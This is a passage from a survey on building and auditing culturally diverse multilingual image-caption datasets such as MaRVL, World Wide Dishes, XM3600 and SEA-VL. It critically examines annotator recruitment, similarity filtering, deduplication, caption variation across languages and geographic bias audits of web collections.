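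Recruiting more people would only partly address the criticism from AlKhamissi and colleagues, who also want annotators to explain their answers, express dissent and help revise the guidelines. But small panels can still produce useful data if the dataset's makers describe them accurately. For example, MaRVL's Tamil list can accurately be described as "concepts named by at least two of five Tamil speakers", but calling it "concepts representative of Tamil culture" would be a much larger claim.

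### Recruiting through communities

World Wide Dishes, a dataset of food pictures and descriptions, shows the effort needed to recruit people who don't work on job platforms. Twelve organisers worked with more than 170 volunteers, according to *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025). By the end of April 2024, they had collected 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages, and 372 pictures.

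The project relied on "community ambassadors", people from a region who recruited contributors there and reviewed their entries. Social media posts, even those written by ambassadors, brought in few dishes, so the ambassadors approached people individually. They also changed the project by asking for a website that would work on slow mobile networks and a shorter consent form in plain language. Contributors asked for WhatsApp groups. About 62% of contributors used a phone to reach the site.

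Many contributors consulted their families. One couldn't find accurate information online about a Cameroonian dish they had grown up eating, so they called their mother and grandmother. A platform that forbids workers to share a task would have blocked this help, and a panel of undergraduates working alone would have lacked the knowledge the grandmother provided.

Ambassadors could also spot gaps that don't show up in national totals. One noticed that the dataset had too few dishes from the Hausa, one of Nigeria's three major ethnic groups, and asked a Hausa acquaintance to share the website. A country-level quota would not have revealed this gap, because Nigeria already had more dishes than any other country.

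World Wide Dishes includes many dishes that Wikipedia lacks. *The World Wide Recipe* (Magomere, Ishida and colleagues, 2024) compared its 765 dishes with World Cuisines, a dataset of 2,414 dishes taken from Wikipedia and its sister sites. It found no match for 462 of them, or 60%, though different spellings may have hidden some matches. The Nigerian entries give a clearer example. World Wide Dishes lists three distinct Nigerian dishes that all count as pottage, while World Cuisines has a single pottage entry shared among many countries, even though it distinguishes ten kinds of Italian stuffed pasta.

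Community recruitment can still leave some countries with very few contributors. A leaderboard on the website credited Kenya with 87 dishes from 21 contributors, Algeria with 85 from four and the Philippines with 33 from one. Ranking countries by number of dishes encourages one enthusiast to submit many. A second ranking by number of contributors would reward recruiting more people. The project also asked for most entries in English and recruited through African machine-learning networks, so it probably missed many people who neither spoke English nor knew anyone in those networks.

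Contributors were unpaid because the organisers had no funding to pay them. Some ambassadors felt uneasy about asking friends and relatives for unpaid work and became selective about whom they approached. Hall and colleagues worry that appeals to African solidarity, or to the fear of exclusion from AI, could become exploitative. They would have preferred to pay everyone, but paying people across many countries was another obstacle.

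Contributors could choose to be acknowledged publicly by name, and several ambassadors became co-organisers and authors. Authorship benefits a researcher more than a cook, so projects that offer only credit will tend to attract researchers, as CVQA did. Projects that want cooks to contribute will usually need to pay them.

A dataset like this also needs upkeep. The organisers merged duplicates, translated French entries and checked who owned each picture. Many contributors had uploaded photographs from the internet without a suitable licence, so ambassadors held regular sessions to explain the rules. The organisers still had to delete pictures of uncertain origin, so the dataset lost some of the knowledge people had contributed. Dishes and their names change, so a budget should cover corrections after release and a contact person for contributors who want an entry changed or removed.

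Magomere and colleagues' month-long campaign took half a year to prepare and ended with 765 dishes. They call their approach "infinitely scalable" because social networks can in principle reach everyone, but Hall and colleagues' description of the same work as "slow, iterative, and very hard to scale" fits these results better. Community recruitment is better suited to building a carefully chosen test set or filling gaps in a larger collection than to gathering millions of training pictures.

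### What to record about each annotator

A total such as "five native speakers" doesn't let anyone check for emigrants, missing regions or disagreement between groups. For each annotator, dataset makers should record:

- the places where they have lived, with the years in each
- the languages and dialects they speak, and which they use at home
- their age band, gender, education and occupation
- their region, ethnic community and religion, if they are willing to give them
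- how the makers found them, what they earned and whether they belong to the research team
- which items they worked on, and whether they consulted relatives or the web

The makers should also keep every original answer under an anonymous number, along with any reason the annotator gave. AlKhamissi and colleagues discuss FLEAD, a method that models each annotator's perspective separately to preserve minority views. Sparse information about annotators limits its use, and it cannot be used on a dataset that publishes only the majority answer.

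Privacy is harder to protect in small annotator pools. World Wide Dishes stores personal details separately from its public data, but even an age band could identify the only contributor from the Philippines. In such cases, the makers can publish totals for larger groups and give the detailed records only to researchers who agree to protect them. Annotators should know about this arrangement before they start and be able to skip any personal question without losing pay.

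## Collecting the pictures and writing the texts

A concept stays in a dataset only if someone can get usable pictures of it. Native speakers can search the web, contributors can send photographs they took themselves, software can filter pictures that a web crawler has gathered, and AI systems can generate new ones. The dataset's makers then decide whether to translate one set of texts into every language or have speakers of each language write their own.

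### Concepts lost for lack of pictures

For MaRVL, two native speakers per language searched the web for 12 pictures of each concept. Liu and colleagues asked for real photographs with a Creative Commons licence, which allows reuse, of scenes that are common or representative among speakers of the language. They also wanted pictures that show several instances of the concept or the concept in use, because these give the writers more to compare. They dropped any concept with fewer than eight valid pictures.

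| Language | Concepts chosen | With enough pictures | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 96 | 95 | 1 (1%) |
| Swahili | 88 | 78 | 10 (11%) |
| Mandarin Chinese | 94 | 94 | 0 |
| Turkish | 90 | 79 | 11 (12%) |
| Tamil | 86 | 83 | 3 (3%) |
| All five | 454 | 429 | 25 (6%) |

Swahili and Turkish account for 21 of the 25 lost concepts. With only two searchers per language, one pair may have searched less persistently or read the rules more strictly. The licence rule may also matter, because a country can have plenty of wedding photographs on social media but few that anyone may legally republish. A general shortage of online material is a weaker explanation, since Turkish has more of it than Tamil.

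The minimum was eight pictures because each MaRVL statement needs two true pairs and two false ones. One true pair and one false pair would serve the same purpose with only four pictures. Using this smaller format for concepts with four to seven pictures would have saved some of the 25, but those concepts would have had fewer test examples.

### Choosing pictures by location

In *Crossmodal-3600*, Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues (2022) describe a way to collect pictures without a list of concepts. For each of the 36 languages in their dataset, XM3600, they wanted 100 photographs from places where people speak it. To find them, they used the GPS coordinates stored with some of the pictures in Open Images, a large public collection. Their program started with the languages that had the fewest candidate pictures, so that languages with more candidates wouldn't use them up. If there were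 too few pictures from the area where a language is spoken, the program searched the rest of the country, then the continent, then the world.

This worked for most languages, but not for Hindi. The program had already assigned the Indian pictures to Bengali and Telugu, so all 100 Hindi pictures could come from anywhere in the world. This matters when testing a model on the Hindi pictures, because they weren't selected to show places where people speak Hindi.

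Coordinates also don't show who took a photograph or whether the scene is typical. Berger and Ponti (*Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, 2024) noticed that 17 of the 100 Ukrainian pictures came from one large protest. Limiting the number of pictures per event and per photographer would prevent this.

### Contributed and crawled pictures in SEA-VL

Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?*, compared three sources of pictures while building SEA-VL, a dataset for the 11 countries of Southeast Asia.

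The first source was contributors' own photographs. Contributors recorded where they had taken each picture and which country it was relevant to, blurred faces and number plates, and wrote a caption in English and one in their native language. At least two people checked each picture. Requiring people to own their pictures avoids the licensing problems that made World Wide Dishes lose some of its entries, but it limits the dataset to things contributors can photograph themselves. Contributors could earn co-authorship through a points system that favoured countries where the team expected few participants. Even so, far more pictures came from Indonesia and Singapore than from Myanmar, Laos or Cambodia.

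For the second source, the team filtered existing web collections by similarity. An image model turns each picture into a vector, a list of numbers that describes its content. Cosine similarity, written s(x, z) here, measures how closely the vectors of two pictures point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. The team compared each candidate x with n reference pictures z₁ to zₙ that were known to show Southeast Asia, and kept x if its average similarity reached a threshold ρ:

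[s(x, z₁) + s(x, z₂) + … + s(x, zₙ)] / n ≥ ρ

The references came from two existing datasets, the Southeast Asian part of CVQA and all of SEA-VQA. To set the threshold, the team scored the pictures in three web collections and discarded everything below 0.515, about 99% of the total. They divided the rest into five bands by score and had people judge whether 50 pictures from each were culturally relevant. In the top two bands, which started at 0.545, about 85% were relevant, so the team set the threshold there. Of the 3 million pictures in one collection, 3,590 passed.

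The team then applied the filter to 1.28 billion pictures from two large web collections, LAION and COYO, and kept 1.72 million. Removing duplicates left about 1.27 million.

| | Contributors' photographs | Filtered crawling |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 85 days | 4 days |
| Pictures | About 10,000 | About 1.27 million |
| Judged culturally relevant | At least 89% | About 85% |
| Captions | By contributors, in English and their own language | By AI models, in English |
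| Caption quality (out of 3) | 2.94 | 2.42 |

The totals are uncertain, because Cahyawijaya and colleagues also give 8,000 for the contributed pictures and 495,000 for the crawled ones. By either count, crawling produced far more pictures per day, and they were only slightly less relevant. Cahyawijaya and colleagues recommend crawling for large training sets and contributors' photographs for test sets, where quality matters more.

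That division of labour makes sense, but the comparison makes crawling look better than it is. The four days do not include the work people did to collect the reference pictures for the earlier datasets. The 85% is also less certain for the final collection than for the sample, because one of the final collection's two sources, LAION, was not among the three collections that people rated. If the raters saw 100 pictures from the top two bands, the margin of error from sampling alone is about seven percentage points.

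### What a similarity filter can miss

The 85% is the share of selected pictures that are relevant. It doesn't measure how many relevant pictures the filter rejected, and that number could be large. If only one in a thousand of the nearly 3 million pictures rejected from the collection above were relevant, the filter would have rejected about 3,000 relevant pictures, as many as it kept.

The filter would also reject some kinds of picture more often than others. According to the coverage Cahyawijaya and colleagues list for the two source datasets, none of the references came from Myanmar, Brunei or Timor-Leste. The filter can still keep a picture of a Burmese temple if it looks enough like a Thai one, but it is much less likely to keep one of a ceremony or a type of cloth that resembles nothing in the references. It will also tend to reject an ordinary Jakarta office, because offices look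 similar everywhere.

Averaging makes this worse. With four references, a picture with a similarity of 0.56 to each passes the threshold of 0.545. A picture with a similarity of 0.9 to one reference and 0.4 to the other three averages 0.525 and fails, although it is almost a copy of something known to be relevant. Ranking pictures by their average similarity to the references gives the same order as ranking them by similarity to one averaged reference. The filter therefore favors pictures near the middle of the set, and a rare subject barely shifts that middle.

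A better rule would compare each candidate with its few closest references. It would find more pictures of any subject that appears in the references even once, but it would also accept more wrong pictures, since a single misleading reference could let in thousands. Neither rule can reliably find subjects that look unlike every reference.

The SEA-VL team could measure the problem by running the photographs its contributors have already supplied through the filter and counting how many pass for each country. If most of the relevant pictures from Indonesia passed and most of those from Timor-Leste failed, the crawled collection would need more references from Timor-Leste before anyone used it to represent the whole region.

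### Removing duplicates

The same picture often appears on many websites, so a crawled collection needs a second filter. For any two pictures x and y, SEA-VL's rule treats them as distinct, and keeps both, if their similarity is below a threshold ε:

s(x, y) < ε

Otherwise, the team removes one of them. This rule depends on how well the image model measures similarity, so the team tested four ways of comparing pictures and had people check the 50 pairs that each method rated most similar.

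| Method | Pairs that were really duplicates | Pictures processed per second |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual hashing (a short code for each picture) | 2% | 48.7 |
| CLIP | 33% | 20.3 |
| Nomic Embed Vision | 49% | 21.7 |
| SigLIP | 59% | 3.9 |

They chose Nomic because it was much faster than SigLIP. In their own test, about half of the pairs that Nomic matched with the highest confidence were not duplicates. The deduplication step removed about 450,000 pictures, and if half of those were mistakes, the dataset lost more than 200,000 distinct pictures. An image model could easily mistake two bowls of noodle soup from different regions for duplicates.

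At the speeds in the table, processing 1.72 million pictures on one small graphics card takes about 22 hours with Nomic and five days with SigLIP. The extra four days would have been a small addition for a team that had spent 85 days collecting 10,000 photographs. The team could also have used Nomic to propose duplicates and SigLIP to confirm them.

### Generated pictures

For the third source, the SEA-VL team tested four image generators: Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and Janus-Pro. The team prompted them for pictures of people eating a named dish, visiting a UNESCO World Heritage site or taking part in a tradition on UNESCO's heritage list. Human raters then scored 50 pictures per category for correctness and naturalness on a three-point scale.

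Real photographs scored close to 3 on both measures. No generator reached 1.5 for correctness in any category. Stable Diffusion 3.5, the best of them, scored 1.42 for food and 1.38 for traditions. Cahyawijaya and colleagues left the generated pictures out of the dataset, partly because of these low scores and partly because of restrictive licences. They also advised against using such pictures for underrepresented cultures.

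This result dates from early 2025 and covers only those four models, so it is weak evidence about current generators. The 2026 results from Lee and colleagues and from Han and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that generators can now produce recognisable food and clothing but have more trouble with rituals.

Better quality would remove only part of the objection to generated pictures. A generator can depict only what it has learned, so it is least useful for concepts missing from its training data, and those are the concepts a dataset like this most needs. Generated pictures may still help where the makers need control, for example to change the clothing in a scene and leave everything else the same, but testing whether models recognise local life requires photographs of it.

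### Spending a limited budget on pictures

Collecting photographs from contributors takes money as well as time. In *Annotations on a Budget*, Ignat, Bai and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that fair pay for a crowdsourced picture is about $1.08, excluding researchers' time. At that rate, 12 new photographs for each of the 25 concepts that MaRVL lost would have cost about $324.

Larger projects have to choose which pictures to spend money on. Unlike SEA-VL, which kept the pictures most like a reference set, Ignat and colleagues proposed spending on those least like existing data. They took 80,801 photographs of everyday subjects, such as toothbrushes and cooking pots, from two geographically diverse collections, GeoDE and Dollar Street. For each combination of subject and country, they averaged the picture vectors and compared this with the average for the same subject in ImageNet and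 LAION. They repeated this with three image models and selected the combinations whose similarity was below average with all three.

The method selected 422 of 1,501 combinations, or 28%. At an average of 54 pictures per combination, new pictures would cost about $87,000 for all 1,501 and about $25,000 for the selected ones. Ignat and colleagues also found countries where a subject looks similar, and report that supplementing one country's pictures with another's improved model performance.

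The 28% does not measure how much of the world needs new pictures, because the cutoff is the average score and a large share of combinations will fall below it even if all of them are well covered. Pictures can also differ for reasons other than culture, such as the camera or the background. Even the United States had five subjects on the list, including medicine and ceilings.

A more serious limit is that the method can't score combinations with too few pictures. The team excluded those with fewer than ten, which removed 3,329 of 4,830 combinations and 31 of 83 countries. A funder who followed the ranking would improve coverage of places that already have some pictures and overlook the rest. It would be safer to set aside part of the budget for the excluded combinations and use the ranking to allocate the remaining money.

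### Translating texts or writing them natively

Once the pictures are ready, the dataset's makers need texts in each language. They can vary the pictures, the texts or both between languages, and each choice lets researchers study a different question.

| Pictures | Texts | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Translated | xGQA | How well a model understands the same question in each language |
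| Same | Written natively | XM3600 | What speakers of each language mention |
| Different | Written natively | MaRVL | How well a model handles local scenes and language together |
| Different | Translated | None found | How well a model recognises local forms of the same thing |

Translating the texts makes scores comparable across languages, because the pictures and the meaning stay the same. But it also keeps the original dataset's pictures and point of view, as in xGQA. When texts are written natively in each language, scores are never directly comparable, as Manea and Libovický point out, because one language's items may be harder.

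Manea and Libovický say that the two-thirds of benchmarks that mainly test for consistent meaning are based on translation, but in their overview they mark the texts as translations in only ten of the 23 benchmarks.

They found no benchmark that combines translated texts with different pictures. In such a benchmark, a sentence like "the bride and groom are standing outside" could appear in every language of the dataset, paired with photographs from Hyderabad, Nairobi and Ohio. Researchers could then measure the effect of language by changing only the language, and the effect of culture by changing only the photograph.

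Translators should see the pictures, because the text alone may not show which translation is right. The English word "rock", for example, can be translated into German as *Felsen* (a rock formation) or *Stein* (a stone). Villa-Cueva, Bolatzhanova and colleagues built CaMMT, a benchmark of more than 5,800 pictures with matching captions in English and regional languages. The five AI models they tested generally translated better when given the picture, especially for culture-specific items and grammatical gender.

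When the subject is local, even perfectly translated questions are a poor substitute for questions written locally. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared translated and native text benchmarks in five Nordic and Baltic languages, and found that translated questions predicted results better on shared school subjects than on facts about Sweden.

A dataset can include both native and translated captions. *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity Across Languages* (2025) describes a method that uses a small number of native captions to guide an AI model in rewriting translated ones. Training on the rewritten captions improved picture search in German and Japanese by up to 3.5 percentage points.

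Another option is to translate in every direction. Suppose speakers of five languages each write 1,000 texts, and translators put 200 from each language into the other four. This takes 4,000 translations and produces 1,000 texts shared by all five languages, while the other 4,000 exist only in the original. Scores on the shared texts would be comparable across languages without basing them all on English speakers' choices.

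### How XM3600 collected its captions

The case for native texts is stronger if speakers of different languages notice different things, and psychologists have some evidence that they do. Berger and Ponti recount an experiment in which Masuda and Nisbett showed animated underwater scenes to Japanese and American participants. The Japanese participants said more about the surroundings and the relationships between things.

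XM3600 lets researchers look for similar differences on a larger scale, because speakers of all its languages described the same pictures. Thapliyal and colleagues wanted captions in a consistent style without translating them. Annotators first rated AI-generated English captions shown with 15 pictures. They then saw the pictures again without the captions and wrote their own in the target language. The team chose batches of 15 so that annotators would absorb the style but forget the exact wording.

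It seems to have worked. One Spanish caption mentions the number 42 on a racing car, which neither English caption for that picture mentions. But all the annotators read English well, followed English instructions and had just studied English captions. This probably made the captions more alike across languages, so XM3600 may understate how differently people would describe a picture if left to themselves.

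### How much more multilingual captions contain

Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, used XM3600 to compare sets of captions in one language with sets in three. They studied English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4 translates every caption into English, so that the same software can analyse them all.
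2. A language model breaks each caption into objects ("dog"), attributes ("brown") and relations ("dog on sofa").
3. The researchers combine the results for all captions in a set and merge different words for the same thing.
4. They count what remains, and compare the average for one-language sets with the average for three-language sets.

The three-language caption sets contained 46.0% more objects, 66.1% more relations and 66.8% more attributes than the single-language sets. The average number of objects mentioned per picture rose from 2.98 to 4.35. Part of the difference arises because captions were fuller in some languages than in others, with 3.41 objects for Japanese and 2.59 for English, but the three-language average is still 28% above the Japanese one.

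These percentages are probably too high, because the sets may differ in size. XM3600 has exactly two captions per picture in English and Russian, and mostly two in the other five languages, so the researchers can't have built three-caption sets in one language for most pictures. If they compared two captions in one language with three in several, some of the gain comes from the extra caption. If a third caption in the same language would have added, say, half an object, that alone would account for more than a third of the 46%.

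Two other comparisons avoid this problem. Ye and colleagues repeated the analysis with captions by two AI systems, which can write as many captions per language as needed. The supplement to the final version, *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (2025), describes a small study in which 10 English speakers in the United States and 10 Japanese speakers in Japan captioned 30 pictures. The study compared adding Japanese captions to English ones with adding more English ones.

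| Captions | Objects | Relations | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, seven languages (XM3600) | +46.0% | +66.1% | +66.8% |
| AI systems, up to seven languages | +21.9% | +18.8% | +20.1% |
| People, English and Japanese only | +8.4% | +7.7% | +6.5% |

The last row is the fairest comparison between people, although it is small and covers only two languages. All three rows show a difference in the same direction, so the effect is probably real, but its size for people may be closer to a tenth than to a half.

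English captions from three AI models contained slightly more objects than captions from one model in three languages, so language differences may not be the reason multilingual captions cover more objects. Someone who only wants a fuller list of what is in a picture could therefore ask more English speakers, or caption it in English with more models. Multilingual captions are more valuable as evidence of what speakers of each language consider worth mentioning.

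### What speakers of 31 languages mention

Berger and Ponti studied that question directly. They left out five of XM3600's languages (Swahili, Bengali, Telugu, Maori and Cusco Quechua) because machine translation worked poorly for them, so the languages missing from the results are again low-resource ones.

They translated the other captions into English, found the nouns and matched them to 649 WordNet synsets in 25 broad categories, such as clothing and food. They also checked by hand which of these categories each picture contained. A category's saliency is the share of captions that mention it. For a photograph of Balinese dancers, both Indonesian captions mentioned a dancer but only one of three Dutch captions did, so the saliency of "dancer" was 1 in Indonesian and 1/3 in Dutch. In a check of 155 captions, the software found 97% of the things mentioned, and 97% of what it found was correct.

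Captions in every language often mentioned animals, food and people when a picture contained them, about two-thirds of the time on average. They mentioned jewellery only 7% of the time. Captions in different languages differed most in how often they mentioned backgrounds, especially the sky, plants and mountains, which fits the earlier psychological experiments.

Speakers of neighbouring languages tended to mention the same things, as did speakers of related languages, but both correlations were weak (0.34 and 0.26). Similarity in sound systems made no difference. The correlation with geographic closeness gives some support to a cultural explanation, because neighbours share surroundings and customs, but it doesn't rule out a linguistic one, because neighbouring languages also borrow words and expressions from each other.

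The study also found that, in all 31 languages, people mentioned more things when shown photographs from Japanese-speaking areas than when shown photographs from English-speaking areas. A researcher who compared Japanese captions of Japanese streets with English captions of American streets might therefore mistake a difference between the streets for a difference between the speakers.

### Language, culture or instructions

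XM3600 has too few captions per picture to support reliable conclusions about any single language. Berger and Ponti therefore used larger datasets to compare English with Japanese. MSCOCO has about five English captions for each of some 120,000 pictures. STAIR Captions has five Japanese captions for each of the same pictures, which about 2,100 annotators wrote. The Japanese captions mentioned clothing about twice as often as the English ones, while the English captions mentioned buildings and furniture about 40% more often.

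The two groups had different instructions, however. MSCOCO told its annotators to describe the important parts of a scene and leave out unimportant details, while STAIR told its annotators to describe only what was happening and what was visible. An English speaker might reasonably have skipped a man's shirt as unimportant, but a Japanese speaker had no instruction to leave out such details.

In XM3600, everyone followed the same instructions, and the clothing gap was even larger, at 3.8 times. The habits of a few annotators could explain that figure, but they are unlikely to explain both results, because 2,100 people worked on STAIR. The difference in clothing is therefore probably not just due to instructions or individual habits.

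Shared instructions can still shape a result when they push everyone in the same direction. Berger and Ponti found that speakers of all 31 languages preferred words of medium specificity, and they take this as support for the theory of basic-level categories. But XM3600's annotators had instructions to name things as specifically as practical, preferring "young boy" to "young child" and "young child" to "person", so the captions can't show which level people would have chosen freely. Translation into English may also turn a precise local word into a more general English one.

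Ye and colleagues had native speakers check their translations. The speakers rated them 4.68 out of 5 on average and judged that they kept 98% of the important information. However, all the captions in this check came from AI systems, and captions written by people may be harder to translate.

None of these studies can separate language from culture, because nearly everyone who wrote in Japanese presumably also grew up in Japan. In a better design, bilingual people in Kenya would describe some pictures in Swahili and others in English, and people in Britain would describe all of them in English. The Kenyans' two sets of captions would then differ mainly because of language, and the two groups' English captions mainly because of culture and surroundings. Each group would need dozens of writers, equal numbers of captions per picture and instructions that don't mention how specific to be.

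## Measuring the bias of a finished dataset

The makers of a dataset rarely know exactly what they have ended up with. Concepts and pictures get lost along the way, and nobody chose the contents of the largest web collections item by item. An audit measures the result. It has four steps:

1. Decide what the dataset should represent, such as the lives of Tamil speakers or kitchens all over the world.
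2. Count what the dataset contains, usually by country.
3. Compare the count with the target.
4. Report how much of the dataset the count left out.

The early audit by Shankar and colleagues, which found ImageNet's American skew, also covered Open Images. They inferred each picture's country from its web address and the surrounding text, which worked for about 2 million of the 9 million pictures. About 32% of those came from the United States, and 60% from six countries in North America and Europe. China and India, which have more than a third of the world's people, accounted for 1% and 2% respectively. The other 7 million pictures could be distributed differently, and later audits have the same problem.

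### Finding the country in a caption

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) audited three much larger collections with English captions, Re-LAION2B-en, DataComp1B and CC12M, which developers commonly use to train vision-language models. From each collection, they took up to a million captions for each of 20 everyday things, including houses, kitchens, roads, beaches, flags and wedding dresses.

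Finding the country is harder than it sounds. "Buffalo" can be a city or an animal, and there is a Cambridge in both England and Massachusetts. The method has four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picks out the place name in the caption, if there is one.
2. Software finds the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a database of places and their countries.
3. The model reads the caption again alongside these matches and names a country, or answers that it can't tell.
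4. A classifier looks at the picture and discards it if the thing isn't visible. A caption about a house, for example, may belong to a portrait of the people who live there.

Basu and colleagues tested the first three steps on captions whose country they already knew. The table compares the precision and recall of their method with those of simply searching each caption for names in the database. Precision is the share of a method's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the known countries that it finds.

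| Test captions | Name search: precision | Name search: recall | Model with GeoNames: precision | Model with GeoNames: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 57,000 captions with place names from around the world swapped in | 24% | 80% | 97% | 91% |
| 1,665 Wikipedia sentences about ten countries with low GDP | 13% | 81% | 95% | 91% |
| 5,000 real captions from LAION | 90% | 28% | 91% | 93% |

Name search finds most places but also returns many false matches. Its reported figures for real captions show the opposite pattern, with fewer false matches but more missed places. This is odd for a method that ignores context, and the paper may list the two figures in the wrong order. The model does well on all three tests. However, the evidence for countries with low GDP comes from Wikipedia sentences, which are tidier than web captions, so the model may be less accurate on real captions from those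 countries.

For the fourth step, three paid workers judged about 600 pictures of each thing, and the team trained a classifier on their votes. The classifier's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.88, compared with 0.69 for CLIP without extra training. It did about as well for most things in five countries left out of its training data, but its score for toilets fell from 0.93 to 0.75. A classifier that misses unfamiliar toilets will undercount toilet pictures from the countries that have them, so testing on new countries matters even when the average is good.

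### Large economies dominate

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that named a place. Africa accounted for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. In each collection, 15 countries supplied between 71% and 77% of these captions, and 12 of the 15 were the same in all three. A developer who switches between these collections will therefore get much the same mix of countries.

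The number of captions per country correlated at 0.82 with gross domestic product (GDP), the total size of a country's economy. Basu and colleagues conclude that wealthier countries appear more often, but "countries with larger economies" would be more accurate. In Re-LAION2B-en, the correlation was only 0.22 with GDP per person and 0.26 with population. A country seems to need both a large population and money to appear often.

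The United States has the largest economy and the most captions, so it could by itself produce a high correlation between countries' shares of GDP and their shares of captions. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) reduces this problem by using logarithms and ranks. The paper audits 16 resources, five of which pair pictures with text. Across those five, the average correlation was 0.78 by either method, so the link is unlikely to come from the United States alone.

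### Captions in other languages

Basu and colleagues also translated Spanish, Greek, Japanese and Hindi captions from the multilingual part of Re-LAION into English and counted them the same way. The table gives each continent's share of the captions that named a place.

| Captions | North America | South America | Europe | Asia | Africa | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.8% | 1.6% | 30.8% | 16.7% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
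| Spanish | 18.0% | 26.4% | 40.9% | 11.0% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Greek | 20.2% | 3.6% | 47.4% | 21.6% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| Japanese | 14.7% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 70.4% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Hindi | 2.8% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 92.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Captions in each language mostly add images from the places where people speak it. Spanish captions raise South America's share sixteenfold, but none of the four languages raises Africa's share. The Hindi figures are the least certain, because only five of the 20 things had enough Hindi captions to include.

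Nayeem and Rafiei found a similar shift in WIT, a collection of Wikipedia pictures. The United States accounted for 20.0% of the English captions they could link to a country, but only 8.5% of a balanced sample of French, German, Spanish and Japanese captions. The ten largest economies still accounted for 53.5% of that sample. They take this as evidence that economic concentration persists across languages, but three of those four languages come from countries among the largest economies. A sample in Swahili, Bengali and Quechua would be a stronger test.

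### Captions that name no place

All these percentages exclude captions that name no place, which are more than half of the data. They made up 55% to 58% of captions in the three English collections and an average of 60% in the other four languages. The 48.0% for the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada therefore amounts to about a fifth of all captions.

The share of captions that name no place varies widely by subject. In Re-LAION2B-en, it was 13% for islands, 83% for kitchens and 88% for toilets. The count for kitchens therefore depends on the one caption in six that mentions a location, such as "Kitchen Countertop Suppliers Calgary".

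The captions that the audit could not place may have a different geographic distribution, because people who write for local readers seldom name their country, while travellers and estate agents usually mention where a picture was taken. The true American share would be higher than the audit's estimate if most of the unplaced captions were written by Americans for Americans, and lower if most came from elsewhere.

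Guessing the location from the pictures themselves doesn't yet fill this gap. Basu and colleagues tested GeoCLIP, a model that guesses where a photograph was taken, on pictures whose captions named a country. It chose the right country for 60% of the pictures of hills, 20% of kitchens and 10% of jewellery, so it was weak on indoor scenes, where it is most needed. They left larger commercial models for future work because of the cost and because web collections have no reliable location records for checking the answers.

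An auditor could instead trace a random sample of the unplaced pictures back to their web pages and work out the country by hand. Even 400 pictures would be enough to estimate each country's share with a margin of error of about five percentage points, if most could be traced. For new datasets, makers can ask contributors for each picture's location, as the SEA-VL team did with its own photographs.

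### More pictures, but not always more variety

A country can have many pictures that all look alike. Basu and colleagues measured this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different pictures a set contains. For N pictures, software compares every pair and puts the similarities in a table. If λ₁ to λ_N are the eigenvalues of that table after dividing it by N, the score is:

exp(−[λ₁ log λ₁ + … + λ_N log λ_N])

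Four identical pictures score 1 and four completely different ones score 4. Two pairs of identical pictures, with nothing in common between the pairs, score 2.

In Re-LAION2B-en, the correlation between how many pictures a country had and how varied they were averaged 0.54. It was 0.93 for valleys but only 0.25 for apartments. Norway had more pictures than Mexico but less variety. Judging by the captions, this may be because Norway's pictures were mostly of mountains, scenery and bridges, while Mexico's covered more subjects, including police and migrants.

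A varied set of pictures can still be unfair. For example, a varied set about policing and migration could give a poor idea of daily life in Mexico. The score also depends on CLIP to judge similarity. If CLIP was trained on few pictures of Ethiopian kitchens, it may treat different kitchens as nearly identical and make Ethiopia look less varied than it is. Asking local people to sort a few dozen pictures into groups would show whether this happens.

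### Why Iceland came first

Nayeem and Rafiei used a fixed word list, not a language model, to match captions to countries. The list has 3,413 entries, including country names in nine languages, nationality words such as "Japanese", and some cities. A country gets four points for each of its names in a caption, three for each nationality word and two for each city. The software assigns the caption to the country with the most points and discards ties.

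The United States had the largest share in four of the five image collections. The exception was CC12M, where Iceland, a country of fewer than half a million people, had 10.24% and the United States had 9.99%. Nayeem and Rafiei suggest that repeated content or quirks of the source may explain Iceland's share.

The word list offers a simpler explanation. It includes German country names and ignores capital letters, and the German name for Iceland is "Island". Any English caption that mentions an island would then count as a mention of Iceland. The authors describe a filter for common words, but it applies to cities, not countries. The points system would make the error worse:

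| Caption | Points for Japan | Points for Iceland | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a small island at sunset" | 0 | 4 | Iceland |
| "an island near Tokyo" | 2 | 4 | Iceland |
| "a Japanese island" | 3 | 4 | Iceland |
| "an island in Japan" | 4 | 4 | Discarded |

If this is right, Iceland is credited with captions that name no country, and countries with many islands lose some of their own captions. This is an inference from the published description of the list, and running the released code on captions that contain "island" would test it. It also doesn't explain why Iceland led only in CC12M, though captions there may mention islands more often. The other audit, by Basu and colleagues, supports the idea that something went wrong, because it found the United States and the United Kingdom at the top of the same collection. It counted only 20 kinds of thing, but islands were one of them.

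The error would barely affect the correlation with GDP, because Nayeem and Rafiei left out countries with fewer than a million people. A faulty count can therefore produce a believable correlation. Small counts can also make a ranking of countries nearly meaningless, as in RedCaps, a collection of Reddit captions in which Canada, China and India had just two captions each.

Word lists still have the advantage of being cheap and reproducible, and a reader can trace a strange result to a single entry, which is much harder with a language model. Whichever method auditors use, they should check a few hundred captions by hand, including some from every country that ranks surprisingly high. Reading ten captions labelled "Iceland" would probably have revealed this problem.

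### Documenting who a dataset is for

Counting countries answers only one of the seven questions in Nayeem and Rafiei's framework:

- Which conventions for spelling, dates, times and units are most common?
- Which countries appear in the captions?
- How does this relate to wealth and population?
- Who produced the content?
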